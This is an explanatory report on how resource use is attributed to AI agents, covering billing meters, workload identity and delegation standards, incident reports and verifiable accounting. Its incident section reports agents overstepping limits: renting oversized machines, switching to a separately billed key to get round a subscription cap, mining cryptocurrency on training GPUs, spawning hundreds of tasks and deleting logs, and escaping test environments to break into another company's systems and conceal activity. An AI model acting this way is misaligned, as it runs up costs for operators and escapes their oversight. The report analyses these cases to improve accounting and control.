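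The answer would be less certain if the gateway's log accounted for only $1,100 of the bill after discounts. The remaining $300 could come from an agent that bypassed the gateway, a person using the same credential, or a gap in the log. Splitting the $300 among the agents in proportion to their recorded use assumes that unrecorded use followed the same pattern, which is unlikely if someone was hiding it.

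### Measurements of serverless billing

Customers can rarely check a provider's meter, but researchers have tested a few services from outside. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms*, studied AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions. On these "serverless" services, the customer supplies a small program, and the provider chooses where to run it and charges mainly for running time and memory. Working as ordinary customers, the researchers launched more than 50,000 copies of their test programs.

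They found bugs in Google's service that let customers use resources without paying for them. They also found that programs on AWS and Azure could slow each other down severely. When customers are charged for running time, a program that takes twice as long because other programs on the same machine are busy costs its owner about twice as much for the same work. The bill records the running time accurately, but it is a poor measure of what the program needed.

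These findings describe older versions of the services. Google has renamed its service Cloud Run functions, and customers can now cap their spending on it. AWS moved Lambda to small virtual machines built for the purpose, and since December 2020 it has charged by the millisecond instead of rounding up to the next tenth of a second. In August 2025 it began charging for start-up time that it had often left off the bill. A program's recorded cost could therefore rise or fall even if the program stayed the same. The 2018 study is still good evidence that a large provider's meter can miss use, but it gives no estimate of how much current meters miss.

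### One party with several accounts

A limit on an account restricts a party only if the party has one account. If each account can spend $1,000 a month, someone with five accounts can spend $5,000 while every bill stays within its limit. The same applies to rate quotas. Microsoft states that Azure enforces no rate quota above the subscription level, so an organisation with several subscriptions has several quotas.

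Splitting use across projects or accounts is often innocent. The forum reply about Gemini recommends separate projects for uses that need different limits, and many companies use separate accounts to keep a fault in one system from affecting another. But to find an agent's total use, an operator then has to know every account whose credentials the agent could reach.

Providers can add up usage across accounts that the customer has declared to be connected. AWS lets an organisation bring its accounts under one that pays for all of them. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google announced a monthly maximum for each billing account, separate from any caps on its projects. Creating more projects under a billing account does not raise its maximum, but a second billing account would have its own.

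If nobody has declared that accounts are connected, a provider has to infer it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. It described linking accounts through network addresses and request metadata, and in one case through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The post shows that a provider can look for such links on a large scale. Anthropic published no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the method links unrelated accounts.

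Each of these signals has ordinary explanations. Colleagues share a network address, a consultancy may pay several clients' bills, and a gateway sends many customers' requests from one place. When evasion is rare, even an accurate test can flag more innocent accounts than evaders. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are evading limits, and a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 950 evaders and 4,995 innocent accounts, so only 16% of the flagged accounts would be evading limits. Suspending them all would cut off thousands of legitimate customers, some with agents doing important work.

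Privacy is a separate objection that applies even when accounts are linked correctly. The provider has to keep and compare payment details, addresses and patterns of use for all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A law firm that keeps its clients' work in separate accounts may not want anyone to record that the accounts are connected. No provider can see an agent's use of a competitor's models unless the companies share this information. A provider can reduce the harm from mistakes if, before restricting any account, it asks questions about the suspected link, has a person review the case and lets the customer appeal.

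## What a credential proves about which agent acted

A provider can accurately bill usage to a credential, but the credential identifies a single agent only if the operator issued it to that agent alone and no other program could use it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% have them use shared keys.

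Workload identity is meant to replace such keys. A running program receives its own short-lived credential after other software checks what the program is and where it runs.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue a credential

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE name has two parts. The first is the trust domain, usually an organisation or department with its own signing authority. The second is a path the operator chooses, such as "billing/payments".

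SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its credential. The operator first registers each name with a central server, along with the properties a program must have to receive it. For a coding agent's harness, these might be running on one of a certain group of machines and under a certain user account.

SPIRE then checks the machine. Every machine runs a helper program, which SPIRE calls an agent, though it is not an AI agent. When the helper starts, it sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, this is an identity document that Amazon issues for the machine and the server verifies with Amazon. In a private data centre, it can be a key held in a security chip or a single-use token. If the check succeeds, the server issues the helper a credential of its own and a list of the names that programs on that machine may receive. The helper then requests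 signed credentials for those names from the server and stores them.

Next, in the program check, the harness requests a credential from the helper without presenting a password or key. The helper uses the kernel to identify the requesting process, then looks up properties such as its user account and the location of its program file. On Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines, the helper can also look up the account that Kubernetes assigned. If the properties match a registered name, the helper returns the credential for that name.

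The credential is a signed document containing the name. In the certificate form, which SPIFFE recommends, it comes with a private key that the program uses to show the certificate is its own. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of one hour, and SPIRE replaces credentials automatically before they expire, so the operator doesn't have to store a permanent key in the harness's files, where another program might read it.

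### What the credential proves and what it leaves open

A storage service that accepts the certificate has good evidence that the caller holds a key issued for that name. If SPIRE worked as intended, a program with the registered properties was running on a checked machine when it received the key. None of this shows what the program is trying to do. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". An agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page still presents a valid credential.

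SPIFFE's specification warns that information in a credential may be true when the authority issues it but false when a service reads it. Suppose a one-hour credential includes the agent's team, and the operator moves the agent to another team after ten minutes. Services may see the old team for the remaining 50 minutes. The specification advises leaving out details that are likely to change, so an operator who charges costs to teams should keep team membership in a separate, dated record.

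SPIFFE also assumes that operators isolate programs well enough to stop one from taking another's credential, but it leaves the method to them. If the isolation fails, a log entry shows that someone used the credential, but not that it was the program named in the credential. Expiry limits the damage, since a stolen one-hour credential works for an hour at most unless the thief can also get its replacements.

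A credential can be made harder to steal or less useful once stolen. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, suggests keeping private keys in protected hardware so they are harder to copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that cloud platforms tie credentials to the environment they were issued for, so they do not work elsewhere. But if two agents in that environment can both use the credential, a service still cannot tell them apart.

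### Why one name can cover many agents

SPIFFE defines a workload as software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and it may consist of many running copies. If an operator names programs by their Kubernetes account, 50 copies of an agent under one account all have the same name. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as identifying one specific execution. SPIFFE allows this because the operator can put anything in the name's path, including a unique number for each copy, but the operator has to choose that scheme and register names as copies start.

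Giving each agent its own name is harder when one process hosts several agents. SPIRE's program check begins with a process number. If a harness runs ten agents inside one process, the kernel reports the same number no matter which agent prompted the request, so all ten receive the same name.

Conversely, one program can become a different agent without its name changing. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (its instructions and permitted tools), the running program and the authority someone else has given it. An operator can change an agent's instructions or model while its user account and program file stay the same, and a SPIRE check of those two properties would not detect the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends rechecking an agent when it or its model changes. To attribute an action, the operator also needs to record which configuration was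 running at the time.

Sub-agents that run inside the parent's process or container can usually present the parent's credential, so the service sees one caller.

### One parent and three sub-agents

Suppose a parent agent, P, starts sub-agents Q, R and S to prepare a dataset for a researcher named Maya. In one hour, the four upload 100 GB to cloud storage: 4 GB from P, 6 GB from Q, 80 GB from R and 10 GB from S.

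If all four use P's credential, the storage log shows 100 GB under P's name. The harness's log shows that S ran alone near the end, after Q and R had finished and while P waited, so the operator can use the upload times to assign 10 GB to S. The other 90 GB came from P, Q and R while they were running simultaneously, and the operator cannot divide it among them using the two logs.

If each agent has its own credential, the storage log shows the four amounts separately. It still doesn't show that P started R or that Maya set the task, unless the credentials also record whom each agent was acting for.

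| Question | One shared credential | Separate credentials | Separate credentials that record delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did all four upload? | 100 GB | 100 GB | 100 GB |
| How much did R upload? | Between 0 and 90 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Which agent started R? | Needs the harness's log | Needs the harness's log | P |
| Whose task was it? | Needs the harness's log | Needs the harness's log | Maya's |
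| Could another agent have used R's credential? | All four share one | Yes, if isolation fails | Yes, if isolation fails |

To give the four agents separate names through SPIRE, the operator would have to register each name and run each agent in its own process with a distinguishing property, such as its own user account or container. This is practical for long-running agents, but registering and checking a sub-agent may not be worth the work if it runs for only a few seconds.

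The harness could instead hold all four credentials and choose one for each request. This is more secure because it keeps the credentials away from the language model, which Kasselman and colleagues say must never have access to them, in case someone manipulates it into revealing them. However, the storage log is then only as reliable as the harness. If a bug makes the harness send R's upload with Q's credential, the signature will be valid and the provider will record 80 GB against Q.

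### Recording whom an agent acts for

Delegation gives an agent authority to act for someone else. If Maya lets an agent use her login, the service's log shows only Maya, and nobody can tell her actions from the agent's. A delegated credential names both Maya and the agent.

The most widely used method is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person approve limited access for a program without sharing a password. Maya approves the access, the agent proves its identity, and an authorisation server issues a token. In the scheme Kasselman and colleagues describe, one field of the token identifies the agent and another the user. A storage service that logs both fields can report use by agent or by person.

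A tool may need to call other services to complete the request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against passing the same token to them, since anyone who obtained it could start new requests. They recommend exchanging it for a narrower token that covers one transaction and contains a unique transaction number. This number also helps with attribution, because each internal service can record it with the work it does.

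*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes another method, in which the human owner signs a credential for a named agent, listing its permissions and an expiry time. The owner can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves. The proposal separates ownership, which determines who is responsible for the agent, from delegation, which is temporary. This distinction matters for charging because costs can arrive after a delegation has expired and must still be paid.

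Delegation is harder to verify when it passes through several agents. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to verify several in a row. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise finds that signed tokens alone do not establish an agent's full ancestry. It proposes that the parent also sign the link to its child. Without that second signature, R could name another agent as its parent and have R's use charged to that agent's owner.

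A delegated permission should narrow, or at least not widen, at each step. In *SARC*, a sub-agent has only the authority that everyone above it in the chain also has, and revoking any link cuts off the agents below it. *SARC* also requires the parent's log to keep each sub-agent's full record. If the parent keeps only a summary of the result, nobody can later tell which agent made the decision.

Giving each sub-agent a narrower permission does not cap what they spend together. Suppose P may spend $50 and gives each of its three sub-agents permission to spend $30. Each permission is narrower than P's, but together they allow $90. To keep the total within $50, the harness or gateway has to add up the spending as it happens.

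The person's session may also end before the agent's work does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says organisations need a policy for whether such an agent's credentials expire, transfer to someone else or require new approval. An operator who lets the credentials remain valid should keep a record of the original approval, or it may be impossible to trace later use to a responsible person.

### Adopted standards, drafts and products

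Much of the work on agent identity takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft. A working group may adopt a draft to develop it further, but adoption doesn't mean the IETF has approved the text.

By September 2026, the IETF's workload identity group (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working-group version. The July text had "informational" status, so it did not set a standard. It treats an agent as a workload and requires each agent to have exactly one identifier. It calls permanent API keys an "antipattern", partly because they do not convey an identity.

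Giving each agent its own identifier solves the problem of shared names only if each running copy counts as a separate agent. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), another of the group's drafts, defines a workload as something that can have several running instances. An operator could therefore follow both drafts and still have 50 copies of an agent under one identifier.

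Other drafts are at an earlier stage. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) discusses how to give agents independent identities and credentials. A draft submitted to the IETF on delegation between organisations lists the information a service needs before it accepts an agent's request, including which workload is acting, how many intermediaries its authority passed through, and which person it ultimately acts for.

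| Work | Status | What it offers for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE's core specification | Stable | A verifiable name for a program |
| SPIFFE's credential based on the WIMSE token | "Incubating", not yet stable | A newer format for the same kind of name |
| OAuth 2.0 | Published and widely used | A token that can name an agent and a user |
| WIMSE architecture | IETF working-group draft | Common terms and design for workload identity |
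| Agent authentication and authorisation | Draft adopted by the working group | Rules for combining the other standards for agents |
| Delegation between organisations | Submitted draft | A list of the questions a standard would have to answer |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed its work in April 2026. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started a separate initiative on agent standards in February.

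The main cloud providers have moved faster with their own products. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, Amazon introduced AgentCore Identity, and Google added agent identities to its Vertex AI platform. A customer cannot assume that one provider's identities will work on another's systems. Otsuka and colleagues found that identity products in general used incompatible credential formats and delegation rules. An operator choosing a product should check whether two copies of the same agent running at once receive different names.

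### The case for agent identifiers, and the objections

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, since an attacker may take over one instance and not another. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as the company running the system, past incidents, and links to any instances that started this one or that it started.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the links between sub-agents and their creator lead investigators to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators might find them anyway by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The same links would let an operator add up the resources that a parent agent and all its sub-agents used across several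 services. OAuth tokens cannot do this, they note, since each token applies to one service and does not link a sub-agent to its creator.

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes three protections against misleading IDs: encryption to prevent changes in transit, digital signatures to prevent forgery, and binding an instance's ID to each of its outputs to prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Both papers by Chan and colleagues are proposals, and neither tested whether identifiers improve investigations in practice.

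Privacy is a serious objection. A long-lasting identifier can work like a tracking cookie, revealing a user's habits to every service that records it, and leaked logs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowing. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the link between an identifier and a person, and disclose it only when someone has good reason to ask. An operator can do something similar internally by putting a random instance number in the resource records and keeping the list that matches numbers to users in a separate file with tighter access.

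The cost is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists implementation expense and the difficulty of connecting to existing systems among the problems still to solve. Chan and colleagues note that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. The need for recognition is a smaller obstacle for an operator who controls the harness, the machines and the gateway, because that operator can start using instance numbers without anyone else's agreement.

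Credentials have limited coverage outside a single organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents themselves have no comparable issuer. Without one, an agent that has misbehaved can return under a new name. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that even on a platform that links instances, a user could avoid the link by copying one instance's inputs into another by hand.

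IDs may also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. With agents, a false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge it. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as their only evidence. The same caution should apply to a charge for resource use.

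### Joining identity records to resource counters

A log of credentials shows who made a request, and a control group's counter shows how much of a resource its processes used. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to include the agent, the user, the action, the time and an identifier for the request, but their minimum list has no field for processor time, bytes or tokens.

SPIRE comes close to linking a credential to the control group of the process that requested it. Its helper looks up the process, and the kernel tracks which control group the process is in. But the credential normally contains only the name assigned to the process, so the storage provider never sees the control group. The operator can link the two only if some program on the machine records which control group the credential was issued to.

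The harness log that ties an agent instance to its container and credential can also show how much each instance used, if it records the control group for each run and the group's counter readings at the start and end. Suppose the harness in Maya's project runs Q in a new control group until 10:20, then reuses the group for R until 10:50. The group's processor total is 300 seconds at 10:20 and 1,200 seconds at 10:50, so the operator can assign 300 seconds to Q and 900 to R. Without the 10:20 reading, the operator would know only that the two agents used 1,200 seconds together.

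Subtraction does not work for memory, because files that Q loaded can stay charged to the group after R takes over. Giving every agent instance a new control group avoids both problems. The agents also have to be unable to edit the log, or one of them could replace its control group there with another agent's.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a layer of software above Linux or Windows that approves and carries out each agent's actions. The layer would give every action a stable identifier and pass it to the tool's processes and logs, so that an operator could match the kernel's records to the action that caused them. Each audit entry would also include the agent, the customer, the task, the reason for allowing or refusing the action, and links to the operating system's records. The paper's listed uses include recording resource use for each agent and tool,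 for a purpose similar to billing.

In R's case, the identifier for "upload the dataset" would appear in the approval log, the tool's log and the kernel's trace of the process that sent the data. The operator could then find how much processor time the upload used without relying on clock times alone.

Agents can still share a control group or a process under this design. Sharma and Shah suggest a control group for each agent or each class of agents, but a class's group would have one total for all its agents. They also acknowledge that it is hard to divide resources fairly when one process runs the models for several agents, and recommend separate processes where feasible. An identifier also doesn't change the kernel's charging rules, so network processing could still be charged to the wrong group.

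The records would be complete only if every tool call went through the new layer. Sharma and Shah say operating system and network controls must enforce this, because an agent with direct network access could act without creating an entry. They suggest comparing kernel traces with the approval log to find such cases. An attacker who took over the layer could bypass its checks, so an outside party would still need evidence that the records and meters were genuine.

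Agent Operating Systems proposes a design but reports no implementation or measurements. Sharma and Shah list audit completeness and bounded overhead as criteria for a future test. They leave delegation chains among several agents as an open research problem, so the design does not yet specify how an action by R should also count towards P and Maya.

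## Incident reports of unexpected use by agents

Operators have mostly had to explain unexpected bills without a log that traces each action from the agent to the kernel. Public reports show which records they used instead. The cases include accidents, theft, and agents using resources for purposes nobody had approved.

### Accidents

In May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, for a job that members of the network thought a $5-a-month server could do. It then repeated the deployment several times, adding duplicate machines. The operator learned of this roughly a day later, when Amazon charged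 their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually accepted $1,894 for the same use, so the final bill is a poor measure of what the agent consumed.

The agent's credential had no limit on spending or on the size of machine it could rent. A request to start a machine appears in Amazon's activity log within minutes, so an alert on that log could have warned the operator most of a day earlier. InfoQ also cites a consultant's advice to set an account rule that blocks expensive machines. Such a rule would have stopped this deployment before it cost anything.

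*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the main first-hand account. Its evidence is largely messages and chat logs, which Lan Tian says may be edited for format and relevance. The bill seemed easy to connect to an agent because the account that contacted DN42 introduced itself as an AI agent, named its user and mentioned its Amazon key. However, one DN42 participant thought the first message did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam. The messages cannot establish whether the agent or a person started the machines. Amazon's log could show which credential was used to start them, but the operator may have held the same one.

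Outsiders may also have added to the bill. A section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (data leaving Amazon's cloud). Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that DN42 members tried to mislead and exhaust the agent. If they made it send more data or do more work, the operator paid for that too.

The second accident, which involved no attack, happened at an unnamed large financial-services company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an agent that was meant to resolve anomalies in the company's accounts. It came across a corrupted record, the tool it used to reformat the record failed, and it kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

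The loop made more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each, and no limit on calls or spending stopped it. A budget alert would have arrived long after the loop ended. Churchill recommends checking a limit before each paid call to block any call that would exceed it.

Churchill attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and to Pogorelec's article about that report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The three accounts therefore count as one source for the incident. Churchill does not say which record exposed the loop, how quickly anyone noticed, or how investigators connected the calls to the agent. That connection may have been simple, since the agent had its own task, but outsiders cannot check it without the company's name or logs.

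The software around an agent can also cause heavy use. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the coding agent Codex describes losing a whole usage allowance on 29 July to a session that produced nothing. Local logs recorded 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in that session. The user had finished larger jobs earlier in the month and blamed a restart loop in the program, not the work requested. The user could trace the calls to one session because the logs still existed.

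### Theft of model credentials

A three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its rented machines and used them to run Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used a cheap model and had expected to pay less than $100, but the keys gave access to all of Bedrock, where Amazon had made every model available by default. InfoQ reported the incident based on a description by Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant.

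As in the DN42 case, the card charge revealed the use. Investigators traced it to the stolen keys, but a key does not identify the thief, and the charge does not show whether the thief was running agents, reselling access or doing something else. An operator who assumed that only their own software held the key would have blamed the chatbot.

Similar thefts have cost much more. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Some victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, a reselling service shifted almost $1 million of model costs to one company while charging customers about $60 a month. In several others, the thieves turned on model services that the victim had never used. The first sign of theft may therefore be a new type of charge, which monitoring only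 the operator's known agents would miss.

Call rate does not reliably distinguish theft from malfunction. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. The accounting agent made about four a second, so a few such agents looping at once would produce the same rate.

Account holders may also be charged more than the spending limit they believe is in place. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) describes Google customers whose keys, issued for its Maps service, could now be used to call Gemini models. One customer whose key was stolen lost $10,138 in about 30 minutes. Another was billed about 17,000 Australian dollars despite believing that a $250 cap was in place. Google's systems had automatically moved both customers to higher billing tiers, with ceilings of up to $100,000. Google refunded both after press coverage.

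### Unauthorised use by an agent

The best-documented case occurred during the training of ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, says that the agent used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task. This happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

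The first evidence came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than a resource meter. The firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to reach internal systems. The team initially suspected a configuration fault or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared their times with system measurements and records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes recorded the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

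Timing alone cannot distinguish between episodes that run at the same time, so the logs of the agent's tool calls were the stronger evidence. Although the sandbox failed to keep the agent within its intended limits, the training system recorded what each episode did separately.

*Let It Flow* does not say how much GPU time the mining used or how long it took to find the cause. The GPUs were already assigned to training, so the mining may have looked like ordinary work in the servers' usage totals. The paper says the mining raised costs but gives no figure that outsiders could compare with the training budget.

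In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, an OpenAI customer describes splitting an image and video job among ten Codex sessions. When one session reached its subscription limit, it moved its work to a separately billed key it found in the project's files. The billing export for 19 July showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. The customer traced this usage to programs the session had written. The month's bill was $812.47, although the customer had set a spending limit of $600.

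The subscription limit worked, but it covered only one way of reaching the model, so the session's use did not count against the subscription and was charged to the customer's other account. This fits the definition of quota evasion, although the customer's post does not establish that the agent understood the limit as a prohibition. The agent may have treated the limit as a technical obstacle to finishing the job.

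Taking away the second route can work. Improvado, a marketing-data company, found that written instructions did not control its agent's spending. Removing a key from the agent's environment cut that spending from about $278 a day to under $2.

The most expensive Codex case is also the hardest to verify. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) retells a user's report that, on 10 July, a request to check a user interface led the agent to start 826 child tasks, many on unrelated parts of the product. The user had no spending limit, and the estimated cost was $78,000. That averages about $94 per task, so a limit on each task would have helped only if it were fairly low. The incident became public 11 weeks later.

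According to Cross, the agent had deleted most of its logs. The user recovered about 2,550 conversation records, but these contained only summary information, not the reason the agent had started so many tasks. The cost and token counts are also hard to reconcile. Local counters for just 104 of the tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the other 722 tasks used none, $78,000 would be $0.53 per million tokens, compared with about $7.30 in the $453 case. The sessions may have used different models or received discounts for repeated text, or the counters may have counted the same text several times.

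### Which records helped

| Case | What revealed the use | What connected it to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | Card charge, about a day later | Messages from the agent's account and its operator |
| Accounting agent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agency's stolen keys | Card charge after $14,000 of use in one day | Nothing, since a thief held the keys |
| ROME | Firewall alerts during several training runs | Matching times, then the model's logs |
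| Subscription limit | Billing export covering the day of the use | Programs written by one session |
| 826 child tasks | Not stated | Partial local records |

No quota or per-agent resource counter is reported to have detected any of these incidents. Card charges and billing exports showed that money had been spent, but the evidence linking the spending to an agent came from messages, files or logs outside the billing system. An operator who keeps only billing records could detect most of these cases and still be unable to explain them.

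### Whether an agent has hidden its use

No public case clearly shows an agent deliberately hiding its resource use from an accounting system. The session that switched keys did avoid a limit, but OpenAI still counted its requests, billed for them and listed them in the customer's export.

The deletion of logs in the $78,000 case does not strongly suggest that the agent was trying to hide its usage. The logs recorded the agent's actions on the user's side, but OpenAI can count tokens on its own servers, so deleting the logs would not reduce the provider's total. Agents also delete files during routine cleanup. Cross attributes the incident to poor control over the task's scope, not to intent.

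*Let It Flow* says that ROME was "quietly diverting compute away from training". This describes unauthorised use that nobody had noticed, but the account mentions no attempt to change a usage record or avoid a meter. The paper lists manipulating logs among the behaviours that a trustworthy agent must avoid, but describes no instance of it.

A more serious example of concealment took place between May and July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 1,200 agents took part. Cross reports that safety researchers called it the first documented case of AI systems taking over outside resources and concealing their activity. Resources used on another company's machines would not appear in OpenAI's own totals. But Cross describes agents hiding what they were doing, and does not show that they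 set out to mislead a system that measured resource use.

People, by contrast, have clearly tried to defeat these controls. Sugue describes a thief who created and deleted short-lived accounts to avoid detection while watching the victim's billing page. Mandiant reports that attackers pool accounts on commercial AI services to get around billing limits.

To prove that an agent had done the same, investigators would need a log that the agent could not edit, showing that it chose the unrecorded route to avoid having its use counted. A gap between the provider's bill and the gateway's log would not be enough on its own, because a badly configured tool can also cause one.

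### What case reports can establish

A detailed report can show that a failure is possible and which record exposed it, but not how common the failure is, because undetected cases are never reported. Detection also depends on how much an operator normally spends. The agency's $14,000 charge was hard to overlook because it was about a thousand times the usual monthly bill, whereas a company that spends $100,000 a day on models could easily miss an extra $453.

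This bias matters most for hidden use. An agent that kept its consumption out of every record would leave no surprising bill to investigate, so the absence of a public case is only weak evidence that no agent has done this.

Companies also choose what to disclose. According to Cross, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had been slow to publish some incidents and said it was prioritizing the most severe. Security companies such as Mandiant see many cases but keep their clients anonymous, and they sell services that address the problems they describe. Individual customers are often more open, but they may be seeking a refund, which gives them a reason to blame the agent or the provider. Their accounts may still be accurate, but a billing export or activity log is better evidence.

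Some later accounts of these incidents contain errors. In the DN42 article, Cross names the blogger Lan Tian as the agent's operator, but Lan Tian was writing about somebody else's agent. A commentary in SC Media dates the anomalies at Alibaba to early March 2026, but the technical report that describes them is from December 2025. The first error is more serious for attribution because anyone relying on that article would hold the wrong person responsible for the bill.

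Collections of incidents carry over these problems and can introduce others. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security company's review of public cases, counts 137 incidents that caused real damage. Its chart lists 10 of them under financial harm and 69 under deletion of data or code, but its text gives 19 and 65.

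## Prototypes of accounting that can be checked independently

A customer who receives a surprising bill usually has to trust the provider's measurements, while the provider has to worry that the customer may understate its use. Researchers in verifiable resource accounting study how two parties that distrust each other can agree on how much the customer used. According to *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* (2011), cloud computing has no equivalent of the trusted meters for gas and electricity.

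### When each side keeps its own meter

Both sides can measure use separately and compare results. *A Peer to Peer Protocol for Online Dispute Resolution over Storage Consumption* (2009) describes this arrangement for storage and explains that the results can differ even when both parties are honest, because they may collect data differently or use different rules to calculate the charge.

Suppose an agent stores 10 GB from noon until 6 pm. A customer that counts every hour records 60 gigabyte-hours. A provider that checks once a day, at 3 pm, and applies the result to the whole day records 240. If it checks at midnight instead, it records nothing. The parties have to agree on how to measure storage before a difference between their figures can be evidence of cheating.

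A customer can't easily measure the processor time and memory it uses. Jin, Seol and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor* that a customer inside a virtual machine sees only virtual processors and memory, while the hypervisor decides how much real hardware backs them. The customer could run occasional speed tests, but other busy virtual machines on the same hardware also affect speed, and a compromised hypervisor could recognise the tests.

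### Meters beneath the provider's software

Sekar and Maniatis (2011), in *Verifiable resource accounting for cloud computing services*, suggested using trusted computing to prove resource use in fine detail. Trusted computing uses hardware features that let an outsider check what software a machine is running. ALIBI, a prototype from 2013, placed a monitor beneath the provider's virtualisation software to track each virtual machine's processor time and memory. Tople, Park and colleagues (2019), in *VERICOUNT*, point out that the provider and the customer then both have to trust the whole Linux kernel and KVM, its virtualisation component.

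Jin and colleagues designed their meter, HRA, so that even the hypervisor could not interfere with it. HRA runs in system management mode, a protected state that processors enter to handle events such as overheating. At random moments, it stops every core and checks how the hypervisor has allocated processors and memory. The hypervisor cannot predict or interrupt these checks. HRA's estimates were 99% to 100% accurate, and it slowed the machine by 0.1% to 0.5%.

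Sampling is more accurate for long jobs than for short ones. If a virtual machine has a share p of a processor and the meter takes n independent samples, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a share of 25%, the error is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 samples but 4.3 points with 100. A monthly total can therefore be very accurate even when the figure for a two-second tool call is very unreliable.

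HRA protects against a dishonest administrator or an intruder, but it assumes that the provider, as a company, is honest and keeps the hardware physically secure. A security chip records which firmware the machine started with, so the customer can check remotely that nobody has replaced the meter.

### How hardware attestation works

Later prototypes used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets part of a program run in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change.

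When an enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code and settings. The machine can then issue a signed statement containing that fingerprint. The customer uses Intel's attestation service to check that the statement came from a genuine processor, and compares the fingerprint with the one expected from the published code. The statement can also include the enclave's public key. If the enclave later signs a measurement with the matching private key, the customer can tell which code produced it.

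This exchange takes too long to repeat for every short job. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) avoids repeating it for serverless functions, which may run for less than a second. The customer checks one central enclave, whose signed statement includes the fingerprint a worker enclave must have to receive a signing key. The central enclave checks each worker before giving it a key, so the customer can accept a worker's signed measurements without contacting that worker first.

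### Measuring time when the operating system may cheat

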